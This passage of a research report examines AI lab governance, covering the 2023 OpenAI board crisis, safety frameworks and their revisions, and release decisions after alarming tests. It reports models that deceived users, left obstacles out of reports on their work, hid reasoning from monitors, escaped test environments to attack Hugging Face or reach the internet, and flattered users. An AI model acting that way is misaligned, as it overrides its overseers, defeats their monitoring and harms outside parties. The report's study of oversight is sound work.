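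Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she also described a wider problem, that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. She privately supported the board's decision, but she was also in touch with Altman about his possible return. Fortune (2026) describes an exchange from those days in which he asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she told him it was very bad. The directors had relied heavily on a senior executive who wasn't prepared to defend their decision in front of the staff.

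### Was it about safety?

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale had conducted for a committee of Taylor and Summers. Its lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the old board and others. They concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. In their view, the old board had acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary came out.

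During the crisis, two people had already denied that the dismissal was over a safety dispute. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision wasn't a response to anything related to safety. His statement is weak evidence, because he worked for Altman and wasn't present when the board made the decision. Shear also said that the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement on safety, and his statement is stronger evidence because the board that dismissed Altman had just hired him.

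OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full findings, and the committee that hired the firm belonged to the board that replaced the one under investigation. Sutskever, who had good reason to be suspicious, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he couldn't judge the investigation itself. Their finding also fits the old directors' testimony better than it first appears to. The directors claimed that Altman had misled them about who had checked the models, not that a particular model was too dangerous to sell. The same facts can be described as a loss of trust or as a safety problem.

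In a January 2025 essay, Altman called the affair a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. He had earlier acknowledged that he should have handled his conflict with a former director more gracefully. Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming in their own dealings with him. Their experience is relevant, but a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has good reason to be candid with the next board.

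Reports conflict on whether a warning from researchers contributed to Sam Altman's dismissal. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery reportedly involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Two sources told Reuters that the letter contributed to the dismissal, but Reuters hadn't seen the letter. The Verge soon reported that a source denied both that the board had received such a letter and that the research had played any part in the dismissal.

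Q* was probably a real project. Reuters later reported that it had become Strawberry, the reasoning work that led to OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024. That doesn't show that it influenced the directors. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, so a sudden discovery in November is unlikely to have been his reason. He also testified at length about the memo's charges, which concern how Altman ran the company and treated his executives. Without the letter or a director's confirmation, there isn't enough evidence to accept the Q* explanation.

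It claims too much to say that the board tried to stop something dangerous and money overruled it. Toner and McCauley themselves drew a version of that lesson in The Economist in 2024, arguing that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they have a point about what happened after the dismissal. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court or shareholder took it away. They lost because the staff and Microsoft could go on without them. Microsoft held broad rights to OpenAI's technology and was offering to hire the people who had built it, so if the board had held firm, much the same work might have continued at a company where the directors had no say.

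The episode is much weaker evidence about how a board would treat an alarming test result. Delaying a model is far less drastic than dismissing a popular founder, and employees could keep working for a company that delayed one. The directors could also show employees the result, whereas in November 2023 they gave staff nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. A clear danger signal might have split the staff, some of whom had joined OpenAI because they worried about AI. But many signals aren't clear, and a board would find it hard to convince employees who were about to sell shares that a 0.8% chance of disaster justified holding back a model.

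### The board's powers since then

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that included Altman. He left in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee would receive briefings on safety tests for major releases and could delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

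The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they oversee charities in the states where it is incorporated and based. Under the agreed terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the model is within the limits of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

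These terms address some of what went wrong in 2023. The committee can stop a model without removing anyone, so its members don't have to choose between doing nothing and risking the whole company. Kolter is also entitled to the safety information that the company's directors receive. But the directors get most of it from management, so his access doesn't help if management's information is wrong. The boards of the Foundation and the company also overlap heavily. The terms required only that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year.

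Musk's lawsuit could have undone all this. He helped found OpenAI and sued it in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission. He sought tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of the 2025 conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company.

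On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland decided in two hours that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) notes that the jurors didn't rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. The jury cleared Microsoft on the same ground, according to the Daily Journal. The trial put the directors' accusations on the public record without settling whether they were true.

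### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard against a board that might put investors first. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

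The trustees are further from the test results than OpenAI's directors were. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks but, according to the filing, have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought management was hiding signs of danger, they would have to act through the directors they choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees at the time of the filing as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to ask hard questions, but none is known for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance in general, not for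 AI safety.

The trust's independence from Anthropic's management also has limits. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trust's fifth seat had been vacant since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason not to antagonise it.

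Vacancies on the board can matter even more. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

Outsiders would struggle to step in if the trust failed to do its job. Sharma points out that ordinary shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the valuation Anthropic was seeking, shares carrying that many votes would probably be worth roughly $100 billion or more.

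The trust could also be easier to defeat than OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, employees who sided with their chief executive, as OpenAI's did, could help overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

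## What rules have developers written for themselves, and who decides under them?

Staff have usually compared a danger signal with the company's own rules before it reaches the board. Anthropic published the first such set of rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Each company interprets its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the best-known promise in the field, to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

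### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment needs a capability threshold, a way to tell whether a model has reached it, a matching set of safeguards, and a rule for what happens if those safeguards aren't ready. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds that the existing safeguards were adequate, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

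Suppose the invented company from the start of this report has made such a promise, and its staff decide that nine workable plans against four cross the threshold. The launch is three weeks away and the filter needs eight weeks of work, so the launch slips five weeks. The sales team now has a reason to want the filter finished. Much of the promise's value comes from this pressure, which starts long before anyone has to stop anything.

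There is some evidence that the pressure works. In its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters, and the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very similar to the policy. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Both accounts come from insiders judging their own work, but Karnofsky was arguing for replacing the policy, so he had little reason to overstate its benefits.

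Deciding whether a model had reached a threshold turned out to be harder. By Anthropic's account, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when the safeguards are manageable, but it is much less attractive when the precaution is a long pause.

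OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

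xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried using plain numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider could check a rule like that more easily than "meaningful help". But the number measures how often the model refuses, and a model that refuses 96% of the time may still be very useful to someone who finds the right wording.

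### Who decides

The table compares Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and xAI's framework of August 2025.

| Framework | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule | Outside review | What allows looser rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | In-house experts, who draft the risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board. It and the trust must both approve if the risk from rivals is a major reason to go ahead | Compulsory for a "highly capable" model with a heavily redacted report, or if the trust asks | A vote of the board, after consulting the trust. Many stronger safeguards already depend on what rivals do |
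| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), with added rules from August 2026 | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | At OpenAI's discretion | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | In-house staff | An internal governance body | No separate body | At Google's discretion | Other developers' failure to adopt similar rules, in wording from February 2025 |
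| xAI (August 2025) | In-house staff | Company management | No separate body | At xAI's discretion | A judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make decisions under the company's own rules are also responsible for its revenue. Their boards can intervene, but Anthropic's directors and trustees normally receive the risk report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The officer, an employee who oversees the policy, also decides what its wording means.

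Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review only for highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to be within a factor of five, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

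In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI does not meet the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere. For example, the threshold would not be crossed if the pace of progress would have halved without AI and AI restored it to its usual speed. The company's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But the definition also determines when an outsider must see the report, so a narrower reading can postpone that date.

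Some of the other revisions in 2026 strengthened oversight, and others weakened it. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an external review and has had to approve the reviewer, which gives it a way to learn things that management hasn't told it. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. Everyone else with clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one director must receive any report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

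The companies also choose which dangers their rules cover. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy in 2026 without explaining why. They guess that the company had come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to make the change.

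The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company got above a D for its plans to control extremely capable AI. Those grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's new rules.

### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

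In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, rebuking a critic who had doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

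Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace from the first version. There it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate.

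Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a risk report every three to six months and publish safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic moved the more demanding measures, such as security that could stop many state-backed thieves, to the list for the industry, and said it could not commit to following that list unilaterally.

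Anthropic's risk reports must cover some models that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. Without such a requirement, a company that keeps a dangerous model in-house would have little reason to describe it to anyone.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then match their precautions. Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and even one is careless. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that situation, and it is probably where people most wanted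 a promise.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

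### Two reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's official reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The two firms in the release example reasoned the same way, and the reasoning can be correct. But Anthropic's version depends on the company being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and on its frontier work doing more good than harm. Anthropic employees are likely to believe both, and a rival's employees are presumably likely to believe the same about their own company.

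Karnofsky gave the second reason in a blog post published the same day. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, but people generally took them to require protection against theft by states. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was much the same. So everyone involved knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and he thought it would benefit the public little. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

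This is unusually direct evidence of what the experiments with auditors could only suggest. Karnofsky, who was close to the process at a frontier developer, reports that the consequences of a finding were putting pressure on the finding itself. He was arguing for the new policy, so he had a motive to stress the old one's faults. But an employee gains little by telling the public that his company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure.

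A sharp threshold makes the strain worse. If a model just below the line faces no extra burden and a model just above it faces years of delay, a small shift in judgement about an ambiguous test is worth billions of dollars. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the penalty, so that the company could describe its risks honestly without triggering a pause. The drawback is that describing a serious risk now triggers little action.

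Developers could also keep the penalty and let someone else judge whether the model had crossed the line. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry, with third parties deciding which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Karnofsky wrote that the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies" was true.

### How critics replied

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its promises, but should still answer for breaking them. He argues that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them makes the next set harder to trust. Anthropic now offers, in his view, "no commitments, only statements of intent". He sees a large difference between the old exception, which applied when a rival had reached a dangerous threshold first or was about to, and a policy under which Anthropic is willing to get there before anyone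 else. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly sets it back.

Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, at first disliked the change and then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer.

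They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and perhaps moved governments, but a risk report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They think Anthropic could have bound itself more without giving up much, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

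Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI. After Anthropic abandoned that position, Bloom writes, the Responsible Scaling Policy became the reason to trust it, and now that reason is gone too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, commented that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for breaking its promise.

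After some readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic added a passage in April saying that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which it described as a clarification of what had always been true. The current text goes a little further, saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where no rule requires one. These statements answer the charge that Anthropic has ruled out pausing, but not Mowshowitz's complaint that outsiders now have to trust the company's leaders to choose well when the decision arises.

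### What happens if a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also contains an exception, in a passage on marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what others have already created. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the type of risk involved. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

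These conditions are stricter than some summaries suggest, but much depends on how developers interpret "meaningfully". In the earlier example, a launch worth $2 billion carries a 6% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, but in 90% of those cases a rival's model would have caused the disaster anyway. The launch therefore adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall risk. An executive could sincerely call that a small increase, but it amounts to $6 billion in expected losses, three times what the launch is worth.

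The requirement that OpenAI remain more careful than its rival sets no fixed minimum for safeguards. If the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI can weaken its own again and still be more careful.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Under Anthropic's old exception, much as under OpenAI's, the company started from strict requirements and could relax them. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and moves up only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Doubt about a rival's behaviour therefore leaves the weaker safeguards in force, whereas under OpenAI's rule it keeps the strict ones in place.

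### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

Before August 2026, critics mainly faulted OpenAI's framework for being vague about how good the safeguards had to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found the structure more sensible than before but said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

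Some of the rules that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 are much more exact. They followed a security incident during internal testing and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that monitor a model's internal activity while it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These now cover all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and all evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. For Astra, they also cover all other work with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

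If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this if-then commitment, unlike in most release decisions, unresolved doubt leads to a stop. The staff on call make the first decision and don't have to persuade the chief executive before they act.

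The rule works partly because stopping a run causes little delay. The teams can halt one training run and restart it the next morning, but a decision to halt the whole Astra programme would still go to the company's leaders. The staff on call are still employees, with colleagues waiting for the run to resume.

OpenAI presented these measures as going beyond its existing framework and promised to revise it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook. But at that point, some of OpenAI's strictest rules were in an announcement, which OpenAI could change more easily than the framework.

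### Why there are two documents

Both companies also publish a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains its basis for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

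Anthropic says the split is meant to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the worst catastrophes. The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, which may differ from a statute's definition. A single document that satisfied every legislature would be longer and harder for staff to use.

Developers probably also have a legal motive for keeping their most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy. California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under its law and can fine them if they don't, so the state could enforce any promise they made there. Developers can aim higher in a voluntary policy without that risk, which may be why these policies are so detailed. But a developer could then miss one of its own safety goals, or lower a safeguard because a rival had done so, and still comply fully with the document that California enforces.

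## What have developers done when their own tests raised an alarm?

Since May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have each restrained two models because of what they found in testing. Anthropic put extra protections on one and limited access to another, and OpenAI slowed one and shelved another. Each model, or a close successor, reached the public within about two months. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI, Google and xAI released models despite testers' doubts, or despite rules that critics thought should have prevented the releases.

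### Anthropic's two precautions

Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether the model helped people plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Plans written with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as plans written with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its capability threshold, which was enough under its policy to require the ASL-3 protections. The protections, filters and tighter security, were ready, so Anthropic released the model with them on 22 May 2025 and published its reasons the same day. The filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists.

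On 14 May, just before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. Such people are very hard to stop, and Anthropic may have promised too much in the older wording, but it relaxed the requirement eight days before having to meet it.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain such software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for about two months and promised these organisations up to $100 million in free use. The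 public had first heard of Mythos in late March, after journalists found a draft announcement that Anthropic had left unsecured online.

Anthropic released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and Dianne Penn, one of its product leaders, called that release "deliberately more conservative". A limited release can also suit a company short of computing power, so Anthropic may have given up fewer sales in the spring than it appears.

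### OpenAI slows Astra

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters that let its most capable models run code or reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

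Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI became alarmed about it a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI had not confirmed this, but it began applying its framework's rule on safeguards during development. It paused all work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and voluntarily told the White House. Axios, which got the news first, thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing development of one of its models over cyber risks.

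The pause disrupted OpenAI's research, but the extent is hard to measure. On 18 August, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra workloads were still paused, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The planned release date had been unclear, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were a delay.

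The extra computing for monitoring, about 20%, is ongoing and easier to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treats it as a more accurate indication of the remaining risk than anything in the launch publicity, since nobody uses that much computing to monitor a problem they consider solved.

OpenAI had evidence that the time was well spent. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

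At a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59% chance that at least one worked, if every attempt were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and checks behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. But the company had to decide what risk was acceptable, and it chose to release the model.

The evidence on misalignment was more mixed. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. Because this makes Astra harder to monitor, the drop in flags is less reassuring. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI's chief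 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company would have to strengthen its monitoring.

On 28 September, less than four weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but Jackson recounts that the institute's Robert Kirk was still concerned because it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI based its own test on the last accident, so a perfect score was good evidence that this accident wouldn't recur, but weaker evidence that different accidents wouldn't happen.

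### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On the same day as the institute's report, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which OpenAI confirmed. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

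*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers benefit from an assistant that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but the same persistence is a fault when the obstacle is a security control.

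OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a Critical model acting on its own, but it doesn't limit how often a model may deceive people. OpenAI therefore relied largely on its own judgement to set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Ruling against its own product was inconvenient because the company's annual developer conference was scheduled for the next day. Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

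The announcement also came during a second, broader pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its new monitoring detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) takes these dates from a statement that OpenAI published in November.

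News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled or delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, while it worked on the failings. On 26 October it published a safety addendum for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

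Many of the changes OpenAI has described making since the summer concern the containment around its models. By mid-November it was training models without live internet access and using teams of its own models to try to break out of the test environments. It could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model also had to pass a safety review before employees could use it outside the research environment, and another before public release.

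There is less evidence that the model itself had become more trustworthy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores on alignment tests represent a decline, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He also credits OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement.

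Leaving out known obstacles is a milder form of the deception that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release. OpenAI may have reduced the deception enough to meet the same pass mark, decided that better containment made up for it, or lowered the pass mark. Mowshowitz reports comparisons only with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so to tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI used each time.

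### When the alarm or the rule gave way

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The formal evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

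Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A few days later, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. It defended the launch by saying it had weighed a few subjective doubts against favourable numbers, but admitted that this had been the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative.

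OpenAI's safety framework covers only severe harm, so no rule required the company to stop. The testers could cite only their impressions, while the other side had data showing that customers were pleased. The public knows about the testers' doubts because OpenAI disclosed them.

Ten months later, with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI did have a rule, but interpreted it as not requiring safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that these measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, adds that OpenAI's interpretation depended on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to measure.

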